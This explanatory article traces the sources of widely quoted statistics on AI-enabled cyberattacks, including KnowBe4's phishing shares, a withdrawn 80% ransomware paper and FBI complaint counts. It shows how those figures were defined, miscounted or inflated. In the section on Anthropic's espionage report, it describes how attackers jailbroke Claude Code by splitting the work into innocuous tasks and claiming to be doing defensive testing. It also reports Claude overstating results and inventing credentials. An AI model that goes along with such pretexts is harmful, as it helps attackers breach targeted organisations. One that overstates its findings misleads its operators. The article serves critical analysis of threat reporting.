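# Where widely repeated statistics about AI-enabled cyber threats come from

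## What do these figures count, and how are they traced?

Statistics about AI-enabled cyber threats are numbers that describe how criminals and state hackers use artificial intelligence to attack computer systems and the people who depend on them. Security companies, AI developers, academics and government agencies produce these numbers, and news articles, laws and risk forecasts repeat them. Four have travelled especially far:

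- Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, wrote that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks.
- KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025) put the share of phishing emails that use AI at 82.6%.
- SlashNext (2023) announced a 1,265% increase in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT.
- Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, listed 99.8% accuracy for programs that solve distorted-text CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep automated programs out.

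Nobody can observe every cyberattack, so each of these figures is based on a smaller set of observations. A figure's provenance is the chain of documents and data that leads from the quoted number back to those observations.

A few terms come up often. Phishing is sending fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up money, passwords or other sensitive information. Ransomware is malicious software that blocks access to a computer system until the victim pays. In business email compromise, a fraudster takes over or imitates a business email account and gets an employee to send money to the wrong place. Telemetry is data that a security product collects automatically from its customers' systems.

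Sources can define even these basic terms differently. One definition in the glossary entry *phishing* from NIST, the US standards agency, covers only email and websites. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, also includes text messages and phone calls. Two totals for "phishing" may therefore cover different crimes.

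### Four kinds of figure

Numbers about AI and cyberattacks fall into four kinds: the share of attacks that used AI, the change in the number of attacks, the success rate in a test, and uplift, which is how much better, faster or more cheaply an attacker can work with AI than without it. People often quote one kind as if it were another.

A share estimates prevalence, the true proportion of cases that have some property. It needs a definition of "used AI", a way to recognise such use, and a denominator, which is the total set of cases. "Used AI" is hard to define. If a fraudster writes an email and has a chatbot correct the spelling, the attack has used AI in some sense, but not in the sense most readers will imagine. The unit being labelled also matters. KnowBe4 labelled individual emails, Siegel and colleagues labelled criminal groups, and the FBI labels complaints, counting any that contain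 a reference to AI.

Of the 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, 16 (0.4%) met the FBI's definition of AI-related. This can't be used to estimate how many ransomware gangs use AI, because victims have little chance of knowing what tools the attacker had. It isn't strictly a minimum either, because a victim can wrongly suspect AI. In investment scams, complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses, and the FBI took the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved. That may well be true, but the gap would be the same if most of the scams had used no AI.

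Interpreting a change in the number of attacks requires a baseline and a counting method that stays the same between the two dates. An increase of 1,265% means 13.65 times as many attacks, which could be a rise from 100 to 1,365 or from 100,000 to 1,365,000. A security product that gains customers or gets better at detection will record more attacks even if criminals send no more than before. The number of messages examined therefore matters, and Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext's 2023 report on phishing* (2023) pointed out that SlashNext had not disclosed it.

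Official counts have the same weakness. Phishing complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 and over rose 714%, from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024. Fraudsters may have targeted older people more, but complainants do not have to give their age, so the count would also rise if more of them chose to give it. There is no trend yet for AI-related complaints from this age group, because the FBI did not record that category in 2023 or 2024.

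A success rate should be reported with the tasks tested, the test conditions and the definition of success. The 99.8% in the table that Searles and colleagues compiled is for distorted text, while the table gives 85% for Google's image puzzles. Test results measure what a program can do, but not how often criminals run it or whether it works on a website that is actively trying to block them.

Measuring uplift requires a comparison group. Suppose 60% of novices with a chatbot finish a hacking exercise, compared with 50% of similar novices with only a search engine. The uplift is 10 percentage points; the 60% alone wouldn't show how much the chatbot helped. A person can attempt an exercise for the first time only once, so researchers usually approximate "the same attacker without AI" by randomly assigning volunteers to the two conditions.

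AI use can be widespread among attackers (high prevalence) while adding little to what they can do (low uplift), and the reverse is also possible. Most criminals might use AI to save typing and become almost no more effective. Or a handful of groups might use it to carry out attacks they could never have managed alone, which would increase the danger even if the share of attacks involving AI stayed tiny.

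### Who produces the numbers

Vendors sell security products or services and also publish threat statistics. They have telemetry from large numbers of real attacks. KnowBe4, for instance, drew most of its phishing data from Defend, an email security product it sells. But a vendor sees only what reaches its own customers, and it chooses what to publish.

Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) studied those choices in *A tale of two cybers*. They collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. Few of the commercial reports discussed attacks on civil society groups, which can rarely afford expensive protection. The researchers concluded that the commercial reports are mainly marketing for paid services, and that vendors favour unusual techniques and prominent victims. One threat intelligence researcher told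 them that an attack needs "something unique" to make it into a public report. This commercial motive can lead vendors to exaggerate a threat, because high numbers help to sell security products, but also to understate it by leaving some attacks out of the record.

AI developers can see the accounts and conversations on their own services. Unlike an email filter, this lets them observe a user asking for help with malware, but they often can't see what the user did next, and they can't see any use of models that attackers run on their own machines. OpenAI published an update on this kind of misuse in October 2024, which Siegel and colleagues cited to support the claim that AI enhances malware. Developers have an incentive to report many blocked attackers, to show that their model is capable and that they are watchful, but also an incentive to report few, to reassure customers and regulators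 that the product is safe to release.

Academics can observe few attacks directly, but they can design comparisons that the other producers lack. Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs, then released the anonymised data and analysis code so that others could check the results. Academics gain from striking findings, which are easier to publish and fund, although disproving a well-known figure can also advance a career. They often have to get data on real attacks from vendors, and the two sometimes work together. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* has four authors, two of whom listed affiliations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two at Safe Security, a security company.

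Governments can draw on complaints, criminal investigations and intelligence. The FBI's complaint center now averages almost 3,000 complaints a day, a volume that few researchers could collect. But a crime enters this record only if the victim notices and reports it. The bureau warns that its ransomware loss figures normally omit lost business, time, wages and equipment, and that some organisations report no losses, which makes the total "artificially low". Agencies also have a stake in the figures, because high numbers help them seek money or new powers and low numbers help them claim credit for their policing.

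Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, showed how a few extreme survey answers can produce a national total. Researchers usually asked a sample of people what they had lost, then multiplied the average by the population. In a survey of 1,000 people from a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 others, so a single person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate. Errors do not cancel out, because reported losses cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit. In a 2006 identity theft survey of about 5,000 people, the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two answers that would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the total. Florêncio and Herley advised readers to give no weight to a survey without a published method, and to discard estimates that report an average loss without the median or some other sign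 of how concentrated the losses are. One extreme answer cannot inflate a percentage of emails in this way, since each email counts only once, but an undisclosed method is just as damaging to it.

### Tracing a figure to its origin

A publisher's honesty or motive to exaggerate doesn't determine whether a number is accurate, so checking the number requires tracing it to its source. The FBI's count of AI-related complaints is a convenient first example because one document contains most of the information about where the count comes from.

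1. Fix the exact wording. The FBI refers to complaints "reporting AI-related information", which is a weaker claim than "attacks carried out with AI". Wording can shift even inside a single document: Siegel and colleagues wrote of attacks "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI" in one place and of attacks that AI "drives" in another.

2. Find the earliest document that contains the figure. The 82.6% appears in KnowBe4's report, in a later company blog post, KnowBe4's *The Clock Is Ticking*, and in a trade press column, MediaPost's *Phishing For AI*. A reader who meets all three may think that three sources agree, but all three depend on one company's analysis. This is circular citation, in which a figure seems to have several confirmations that in fact depend on one another or on a single original.

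3. Find the passage that states the method. In the FBI's case it is a one-line definition in an appendix, well away from the headline number. The chapter that presents the count has the title "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Used in Cybercrime", and a reader who stopped there would come away with the wrong idea of what the bureau had counted.

4. Name the numerator and the denominator. Here they are 22,364 complaints that mention AI and 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds. If either is missing, the percentage has no clear meaning.

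5. Redo the arithmetic. The division gives 2.2%. But the crime types that the FBI lists for AI-related complaints add up to only 13,496, and those for all complaints to 768,452, so many complaints evidently have no entry in these tables. On the smaller totals the share is 1.8%. The difference is minor in this instance, but it shows the risk of taking a numerator from one table and a denominator from another.

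6. List what changed in each retelling. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, turned attacks by groups that use AI into attacks "powered by artificial intelligence". MediaPost gave the start of KnowBe4's sample as September 2004 instead of September 2024, and so stretched five months of email into two decades.

7. Look for an independent measurement, which means a different observer with different data on the same quantity. The last condition is the one that people forget. Of the 191,561 phishing complaints to the FBI in 2025, 803 mentioned AI, or 0.4%, but this cannot refute KnowBe4's 82.6%. The complaints record what victims noticed and chose to mention, whereas KnowBe4 analysed the emails themselves.

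A trace can end in several places, and the best is data that an outsider can examine, such as the files that Searles and colleagues released on human CAPTCHA solving. They took their 99.8% figure for automated programs from earlier research, so anyone checking it has to consult that work.

Many traces end at an unexplained assertion. Siegel and colleagues, for example, wrote that phishing scams and deepfake fraud linked to AI rose by 60% in 2024, but gave no source or method for the number in that passage. The figure therefore lacks support, but the threat isn't necessarily small, since the true increase could be lower or higher than 60%.

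Some figures are projections. KnowBe4's researchers predicted that by 2027 it would be impossible to improve detection by grouping phishing emails into campaigns. No observation from 2025 could confirm this, but writers who repeat a forecast from another article can easily present it as current fact.

Finally, a trace can lead to a dead link. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, MIT's business school, Sloan, removed the working paper behind the 80% ransomware figure after security researchers criticized it, and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. Withdrawing a document doesn't correct the articles that have already quoted it, and it makes their claims harder to check. The trace can then continue only if someone has kept a copy.

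## How much of real attacks is done with AI?

Nobody has measured what share of cyberattacks involves AI, but people often cite two figures of about 80% instead. One, from Siegel and colleagues, is a share of ransomware incidents. The other is Anthropic's November 2025 estimate that its AI model Claude had done 80–90% of the work in one espionage campaign. One campaign can't show how common such campaigns are, so the two figures do not support each other.

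### The arithmetic behind the ransomware figure

Siegel and colleagues got 80.83% by dividing 2,272 incidents by 2,811. The 2,272 are all the attacks they recorded for eight gangs they called AI-enabled. The paper contains no evidence from individual incidents that AI was used.

That would be a large leap even if all eight gangs had used AI for something. Many ransomware gangs work as a service: a core group maintains the software, and outside criminals, called affiliates, carry out the attacks and share the profits. LockBit alone contributed 815 incidents to the total. *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023), an advisory by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, says LockBit attacks vary significantly because so many unconnected affiliates take part. If one affiliate has a chatbot write its phishing emails, that reveals little about how the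 others work.

The denominator also leaves out every attack by gangs outside a list of ten. A table later in the paper gives yearly incident counts for the "top 10 AI associated" ransomware gangs, and its 2024 column adds up to exactly 2,811. The figure is therefore eight gangs' share of the ten gangs' incidents in 2024. The other two gangs, Play with 340 incidents and Medusa with 199, account for the remaining 19%. The table calls both of them AI-associated too, so the share would be 100% by the paper's own labels.

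Readers could hardly have learned this from the coverage. Çelebi (2025) wrote on the news site Dataconomy that 80% of attacks "now rely on AI" and that only 20% were not AI-based. That 20% consists of Play and Medusa.

The paper also describes its total inconsistently. In the text, the 2,811 incidents cover 2023 and 2024, but the table lists 5,562 for the ten gangs over those two years. Next to a chart, Siegel and colleagues wrote that the ten gangs accounted for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks. That would describe how concentrated the ransomware business is and have no bearing on AI. Readers can't tell which version they meant, because the paper gives no total for all gangs and doesn't name the source of its incident counts.

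Public counts of ransomware attacks often come from leak sites, where gangs publish the names and stolen data of victims who refuse to pay. CISA and its partners warned that these sites show only a portion of LockBit's victims, sometimes months after the attack. The table lists 117 RansomHub attacks in 2023, but the FBI's *#StopRansomware* (2024) advisory on that gang dates its start to February 2024. RansomHub grew out of earlier operations called Cyclops and Knight, so Siegel and colleagues may have included attacks under those names, though they did not mention doing so.

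### The references for each gang

The percentage depends entirely on the decision to call the eight gangs AI-enabled. Siegel and colleagues gave one reference for each.

| Gang | Incidents in 2024 | Reference given |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Black Basta | 189 | US government advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | US government advisory |
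| Akira | 314 | Web article predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Cactus | 93 | Blog post by the vendor Darktrace on detecting the gang |
| DragonForce | 84 | Page by the vendor Halcyon on an attack on one company |
| FunkSec | 74 | Report by the vendor Check Point on "AI-powered ransomware" |

The LockBit advisory mentions AI once, in its general advice on staff training, where the agencies warned that tools such as ChatGPT make it harder to tell legitimate emails from malicious ones. They did not report that LockBit used such tools. They documented a long list of freely available software that affiliates had repurposed, including remote-access programs, network scanners and a tool that extracts passwords from Windows.

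The RansomHub advisory describes similar methods. Affiliates got in through phishing emails, known software flaws (one dating from 2017) and password spraying, which means trying passwords across many accounts. They took ready-made attack code from public websites. The FBI's *#StopRansomware* (2023) advisory on ALPHV describes callers who posed as a company's IT staff to get employees' passwords, and it does not mention AI.

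The Akira reference, judging by its title, is a forecast that the gang was "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025, but Siegel and colleagues used it to label attacks from 2024. The titles of the Cactus and DragonForce references do not mention attackers using AI. Only the FunkSec reference reports that the gang itself used AI.

The share of incidents counted as AI-enabled depends heavily on the standard of evidence. Removing LockBit, RansomHub and ALPHV from the count leaves 754 incidents, or 26.8% of the total. Removing Black Basta too would exclude every gang whose only reference is a government advisory, and lower the share to 20.1%. If only FunkSec counts as AI-enabled, the share is 2.6%.

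None of these figures is an estimate of how much ransomware involves AI. The 2.6% still counts every FunkSec attack as an AI attack, and its denominator still covers only ten gangs. The other seven gangs may also have used AI without leaving evidence in these references. But the 81% isn't a measurement, because checking the footnotes can reduce it to 3%.

### The rest of the paper

The remaining pages do not supply the missing evidence. One table lists 29 "AI-powered threat actors", including both state hacking groups and criminals. Its labels, such as "Malware" and "Data Exfiltration", describe the type of attack but not what AI did in it. Siegel and colleagues began to explain how they had chosen the groups, but the sentence breaks off before giving a criterion. Play and Medusa, which the other table calls AI-associated, are not among the 29.

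Another passage describes six capabilities of AI-powered ransomware and gives examples of each. Clop avoids encrypting unimportant files, REvil set its ransom demands according to what the victim could afford, and Conti looked for backups before it started encrypting. A simple script or a person can do all of this. Siegel and colleagues also wrote that LockBit 3.0 "uses AI models" to choose when to encrypt. Their evidence was that it often strikes at night, at weekends or on holidays, but criminals who know office hours would choose the same times.

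Some of the paper's examples are wrong. It presents WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered attacks, but both are malware from 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and spread on their own by following fixed instructions to exploit weaknesses in Windows networks. Other examples are demonstrations by researchers. The reference for EyeSpy, one of the more recent examples, describes it as a proof of concept, and Siegel and colleagues acknowledged near the end of the paper that some of the functions they described came from "controlled environments".

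The paper does cite two 2024 news articles about malicious code that looked AI-written, as well as accounts from Microsoft and OpenAI of hackers using AI models. Judging by their titles, none of these sources is about the eight ransomware gangs. They support the conclusion that some attackers were using AI by 2024, whether or not the 80% figure is right.

### Criticism and withdrawal

The paper appeared in April 2025, and news sites were still repeating its figure in September. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont then publicly criticized it. He objected that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, and that "CISA never said AI anywhere", according to a repost of *MIT releases, then quietly removes, nonsense AI cybersecurity paper*. That last remark is slightly too strong given the LockBit advisory, but he was right in substance because the agencies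 had not reported that LockBit used AI.

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher known for stopping the spread of WannaCry in 2017, made a similar argument. He wrote that the paper never explained how it determined that a gang used AI, and that it seemed to count any use of AI for any purpose. He added that several of the groups it named had died out before 2023. This damages the paper's credibility but does not change the 80.83%, since all eight gangs in the calculation have recorded attacks in 2023 and 2024.

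Both men also said that they tracked many of these gangs professionally and knew the gangs did not use AI. Their testimony deserves more weight than an unexplained label because they see actual attacks. Still, it is hard for outsiders to prove that a gang does not use AI. An investigator can establish that the malware contains no AI model, but would have much more trouble ruling out that someone in the gang used a chatbot to translate a ransom note.

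The critics suspected a commercial motive. Safe Security, where two of the four authors worked, sells an AI security product, and Beaumont complained that the company used the paper to promote it. Techzine reported that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on the company's board, although Beaumont said they sat on a technical advisory board, which usually has less responsibility. The paper also recommends automated, AI-driven assessment of cyber risk, citing a Safe Security blog post about how the company is transforming cyber risk management.

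MIT Sloan took the paper down and replaced it with a notice that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Siegel told reporters he and his colleagues were working on a new version as fast as possible. He said the paper's main points were the growing use of AI in ransomware attacks, the need to "find a way to measure it", and the steps companies could take to prepare. If there was still no way to measure AI use, the original percentage could not have measured it.

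TechRadar and Techzine both added that Google's AI search summary had called the 80% figure unsupported. This isn't independent confirmation, because such summaries draw on what other people have published. The archived copy Hutchins linked to, which the Internet Archive saved in July 2025, is more useful because anyone can use it to repeat the calculations above.

Beaumont went further than criticising the paper. He wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", in a passage reproduced in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. This was an overstatement, because some months earlier, in August 2025, Anthropic had reported that a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, and that another user with little technical skill had used it to develop ransomware for sale. Two cases don't show how common generative AI ransomware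 is, but they are enough to refute the claim that it doesn't exist.

### Anthropic's 80–90%

Anthropic's figure comes from *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands and operate other software. They got around its safeguards by breaking the attack into small, harmless-looking tasks and telling Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm.

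Claude then examined the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scanning a system to breaking into it. Anthropic estimated that people had to step in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, and that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

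The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude overstated what it had found and sometimes invented passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks at the time.

The share of an attack done by AI can vary greatly depending on how the work is measured. Suppose Claude sends 5,000 requests during an attack and a person makes five decisions. Claude did 99.9% of the work if we count actions. If each decision took an expert two hours and Claude ran for ten hours, each did half of the work measured by time. Anthropic based its 80–90% estimate on the pace and pattern of activity, but did not publish a calculation that others could repeat. The estimate is best read as an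 informed judgement that AI carried out most of the steps while people supervised.

Anthropic soon corrected the attack speed in its announcement from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often multiple per second. The corrected rate is far lower, and ordinary automated scanning tools can easily reach it. The correction did not affect the 80–90% figure, but it showed how easily an impressive number could get into a report that outsiders had no means of checking.

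Security researchers complained above all about missing technical details. Reports on hacking campaigns normally include indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses and digital fingerprints of malicious files that other organisations can search their own systems for. The FBI advisory on ALPHV, for example, has several pages of them. Anthropic published none, and it did not name the victims or release the hackers' instructions to Claude. Some critics also doubted that Claude was so capable. Dan Tentler, of the security firm Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. That objection is much weaker now, because AI systems' measured hacking skill rose steeply in 2026.

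The missing details are a more lasting problem, because only Anthropic can supply them. It has far better evidence of what Claude did than any outsider, because it holds the logs of what the hackers typed, what Claude answered, and which commands it ran and when. A victim's investigators might see the same commands arrive on their network, but could not tell from them whether a person or a program had made each choice.

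Anthropic could see less of what the humans did. It could not observe planning in meetings, work with other tools or help from another company's model. All of that counts toward the total behind "80–90% of the work", so AI's true share would be smaller if any of it went unseen. The logs are also weak evidence of success, since Claude sometimes claimed results it had not achieved, and confirming a break-in requires evidence from the victim.

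The public sources behind Siegel and colleagues' 80% figure don't support it when checked. Anthropic's 80% figure rests on direct observation of a real attack, but the underlying evidence is held inside the company, so outsiders can't check it. It is still good evidence that AI could run most steps of an espionage operation in 2025, even if the true share of the work was 60% or 95%.

### What investigators find

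Incident responders, whom organisations call in after a break-in, see a broader range of attacks than any one AI developer does. Beaumont, an incident responder, wrote that response companies all say attackers get in mainly through stolen passwords and unpatched devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls.

Published figures mostly agree with him. *M-Trends 2025* covers investigations by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, in 2024, the same year as Siegel and colleagues' counts. Among cases where Mandiant could identify how the attackers got in, 33% began with an exploited software weakness, 16% with stolen credentials and 14% with phishing emails. Mandiant is a vendor too, but its staff examined the attacked systems directly.

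CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, has a smaller and less commercial set of cases. It responded to nine significant incidents in 2025, and attackers had exploited a vulnerability in seven of them. Two of those seven involved a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a fix is available. CERT-EU also reported that attackers increasingly used AI and that AI-generated deepfakes became more common, but its summary gives no figures for either trend. Nine incidents would also be too few for a reliable percentage, and EU institutions attract more spies than the average company.

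These figures record how attackers got into a system, not how they prepared, so comparing them with the 80% can't show that AI plays almost no part. An attacker who exploits an unpatched firewall may have found the weakness by hand, bought the attack code or had an AI model write it, and all three would appear in the same category. The routes were ordinary, though, so defenders in 2024 and 2025 still had most to gain from familiar measures such as fixing known weaknesses and protecting passwords.

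Some researchers ask breached organisations directly about attackers' use of AI. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 600 organisations breached between March 2024 and February 2025. Attackers had used AI in 16% of the breaches, most often to write phishing messages or create deepfakes. This figure is a more direct measure of AI use in attacks than the ransomware paper's count of gangs, because it counts individual breaches. But like the FBI's count of complaints that mention AI, it depends on what victims noticed or suspected, so it could be too low or too high. Victims may recognise a deepfake video call afterwards, but they may be unable to tell whether a chatbot or a fluent criminal wrote a convincing email.

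Victims miss most uses of AI because attackers usually run it on their own computers or through an online service, and only the product reaches the victim. Compiling a program into the form that a computer runs removes most comments and other stylistic hints in the source code that AI wrote it. If an attacker uses AI to choose targets, read stolen documents or decide on a ransom, the victim's systems may hold no trace of it. Even an AI agent that conducts the whole intrusion uses the same commands and tools as a human hacker. Speed can be a clue, but conventional scripts are also fast.

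Investigators can prove AI use when they find evidence of it from the attacker's side. Malware sometimes contains the instructions it sends to an AI model, or the access key for an online AI service. Uncompiled scripts may still contain the tidy explanatory comments typical of chatbots. An AI developer may recognise the activity in its logs, as Anthropic did. Such evidence is more likely to expose attackers who are careless or use closely monitored services. A disciplined group that runs an open model on its own hardware would avoid leaving any of it, so counts of confirmed cases are likely to miss some of the most capable users.

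Amazon's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker used commercial AI services to plan the campaign and write tools, but got in through weak passwords and login pages left open to the internet. The attacker mostly failed against better-protected systems and moved on. AI seems to have increased the scale of the attacks more than their sophistication. Attacks by people using AI agents became far more common in autumn 2026.

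Amazon knew the attacker had used AI because the attacker had left AI-generated attack plans and the tools' source code on an unprotected server. Investigators with only the firewalls to examine would have seen someone logging in with a weak password.

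## Are four in five phishing emails written with AI?

No public evidence shows that AI wrote four in five phishing emails. KnowBe4's 82.6% figure covers emails with "some use of AI", and the company does not explain in its reports how it detected that use. Researchers who checked their detector against emails from before ChatGPT found AI-generated text in about half of spam in April 2025, but in only 14% of business email compromise messages. Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to spot phishing, saw signs of AI in fewer than 5% of emails a month for most of 2025, then in 56% that December.

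### What KnowBe4 counted

The 82.6% is a share of the phishing emails that KnowBe4's Defend product detected between 15 September 2024 and 14 February 2025. In the press release for its March 2025 report, KnowBe4 (2025) wrote that this share "exhibited some use of AI". The company came closest to defining that phrase in October 2025, when it gave three examples of what it counted: AI-generated text, AI-generated payloads, and AI that automates personalisation. A payload is the harmful part of an attack, such as a malicious link or attachment. By these examples, an email written entirely by a person can still count. In one ransomware attack that KnowBe4 analysed, for instance, the criminals had padded the malicious file with AI-generated filler to confuse security scanners.

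To apply the definition, an analyst or a program has to infer from an email's features that AI produced it. KnowBe4 did not report which features it looked for, how many emails it examined or how often it was wrong. Personalisation is an especially doubtful sign, because ordinary mail-merge software has put names into bulk email for decades. In April 2026 KnowBe4 listed addressing the recipient by name and matching a company's branding among the techniques that AI lets criminals use at scale. A rule that treated either technique as a sign of AI would wrongly count many phishing emails made without it.

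KnowBe4 has published five versions of the share:

| Report | Emails covered | Share with some use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| KnowBe4, March 2025 | All of 2024 | 73.8% |
| KnowBe4, March 2025 | September 2024 to February 2025 | 82.6% |
| KnowBe4, October 2025 | All of 2024 | 79.9% |
| KnowBe4, October 2025 | 2025 so far | 84% |
| KnowBe4, April 2026 | The previous six months | 85.76% |

Between March and October 2025, KnowBe4 raised its figure for 2024 by 6.1 percentage points. It may have improved its detection or changed its definition, but it did not comment on the difference. The revision is larger than the 5.9-point increase the company reported from 2024 to early 2026, so readers can't tell how much of that increase comes from criminals using AI more and how much from changes in how KnowBe4 counts.

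A related statistic, the share of phishing emails that are polymorphic, is even less stable. Polymorphic emails are nearly identical but differ in small details, which helps them get past filters that look for exact copies. In March 2025 KnowBe4 reported that 76.4% of phishing emails in 2024 had at least one polymorphic feature. But the monthly chart below that sentence peaks at 74.3%, and a yearly share can't exceed its highest month. The October 2025 report gives 26.8% for the same year, and the April 2026 report gives 56.9%, which is about the average of the twelve months in the original chart.

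This matters because KnowBe4 links polymorphism closely to AI. It found some use of AI in 90.9% of polymorphic emails in 2024. If 76.4% of phishing emails were polymorphic and 73.8% of all phishing emails used AI, then only about 18% of the non-polymorphic ones did. With the later figure of 56.9% for polymorphic emails, that share would be about 51%. The gap may exist because AI makes polymorphic campaigns much easier to run, or because KnowBe4 treated the variation itself as a sign of AI. Criminals don't need AI to vary an email, though. Several of the subject lines that KnowBe4 printed as examples end in random strings such as "#0xbar#ag6qc", which a few lines of ordinary code can produce.

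The April 2026 report also discusses whether people or large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) now write phishing emails. KnowBe4 called it "a blended approach" and noted that the average phishing email had grown from 497 characters in 2022 to 1,011. Chatbots do make long emails easier to write, but length is at best a weak sign of AI. The company's own averages fell from 1,058 characters in March 2025 to 880 in October, then rose to 1,011, while the share of phishing emails it said used AI rose throughout.

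KnowBe4's analysts have published much better evidence about individual campaigns. *What AI Can’t Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* (2026) describes an extortion email that still contained a chatbot's introductory line, "Here is the message formatted and divided into sections:". A fake Google billing page had code comments explaining, in Chinese and English, how the attack worked. Another email contained a hidden, invented conversation about takeaway food, including a division sum for sharing the leftovers, to make the message look harmless to filters.

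The leftover introductory line is close to proof that a chatbot was involved. Other clues on the analysts' list, such as heavy use of emojis, are weaker because people use emojis too. The analysts repeated the 86% figure in the same article but did not say that anyone had reached it by counting such traces.

The claim has grown stronger with repetition. KnowBe4 (2026) put "86% of Phishing Attacks are AI Driven" at the top of its press release for the April 2026 report, but the report's question-and-answer pages refer to attacks "using artificial intelligence in some form". Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer does AI make phishing worse* misreported this share as "a roughly 86% increase". ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has also reused the earlier KnowBe4 figure.

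### What Egress said in 2023

KnowBe4 acquired Defend, then called Egress Defend, when it bought the British email security company Egress. It completed the purchase on 9 July 2024 (KnowBe4, 2024). Jack Chapman, who ran threat intelligence at Egress, took the same role at KnowBe4 and introduced all three of the reports above.

In October 2023, in an earlier edition of the same series, Egress asked Chapman whether anyone could tell if a chatbot wrote a phishing email. He answered that "no person or tool can definitively tell you". He explained that detectors become more accurate with longer texts and often need at least 250 characters. Of the phishing emails Egress had seen, 44.9% were shorter than that and another 26.5% were shorter than 500 characters. He concluded that detectors would work unreliably or not at all on 71.4% of attacks. Attackers could also paraphrase a chatbot's output before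 sending it.

The 71.4% is the proportion of short emails. Egress did not report running a detector on them, and it gave no source for the 250-character minimum. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Generated Phishing Emails Almost Impossible to Detect, Report Finds* (2023) nevertheless presented the number as a failure rate, writing that detectors cannot tell whether a chatbot or a person wrote an email "in three cases out of four".

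Chapman's answer is hard to reconcile with the later statistics. A detector that can't judge emails under 250 characters can flag at most 55.1% of the emails in Egress's data. Less than 18 months later, KnowBe4 reported 82.6%. Its summary page also shows a 53.5% year-on-year increase beside that figure. If that is a relative increase, it implies a share of about 54% in the winter of 2023–24, when Chapman thought nobody could tell whether a phishing email was written with AI.

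There are innocent explanations. Phishing emails had become longer by 2025, and detectors may have improved. KnowBe4 can also examine an email's code, its attachments and the pages it links to, while Chapman was answering a question about who wrote the text. He had ruled out a definitive answer for any one email, but an unreliable detector can still give a good estimate of the share written with AI in a large group of emails if its error rates are known.

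Some phishing emails also have no text to test for AI writing, because they consist of a single clickable image. KnowBe4 found that 36.9% of polymorphic attacks contained invisible characters meant to disrupt software that analyses language. Even a perfect text detector would flag a phishing email that a criminal had copied by hand from a real company's AI-written notification, although the criminal had used no AI.

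### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-written emails that it flags, so a sensitivity of 95% means that it misses 5% of them. Its false-positive rate is the share of human-written emails that it wrongly flags. The flagged emails are a mixture of correct and false alarms:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

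Solving for the true share gives the prevalence correction:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

KnowBe4 has published neither error rate. The table below shows how many of 1,000 phishing emails would really involve AI if KnowBe4's method flagged 826 of them, assuming a sensitivity of 95%.

| False-positive rate | Emails that really involve AI | AI emails flagged | Human emails flagged |
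|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 854 (about 85%) | 811 | 15 |
| 50% | 724 (about 72%) | 688 | 138 |
| 80% | 173 (about 17%) | 165 | 661 |

The same observation could mean that AI was used in 85% of phishing emails, if the detection method's false-positive rate is 10%, or in 17%, if the rate is 80%. At 10%, correcting for detection errors raises the share slightly, because the AI-written emails the method misses outnumber the human-written ones it flags. At a false-positive rate of 80%, four-fifths of the flagged emails are false alarms.

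A false-positive rate of 80% would be terrible for a program that analyses writing style, but it's more realistic for a loose rule. If a method counted an email as AI-written whenever it used the recipient's name, copied a company's branding or differed slightly from other emails in its campaign, most human-written phishing might qualify. There is no evidence that KnowBe4 used such a rule, though its publications don't exclude the possibility.

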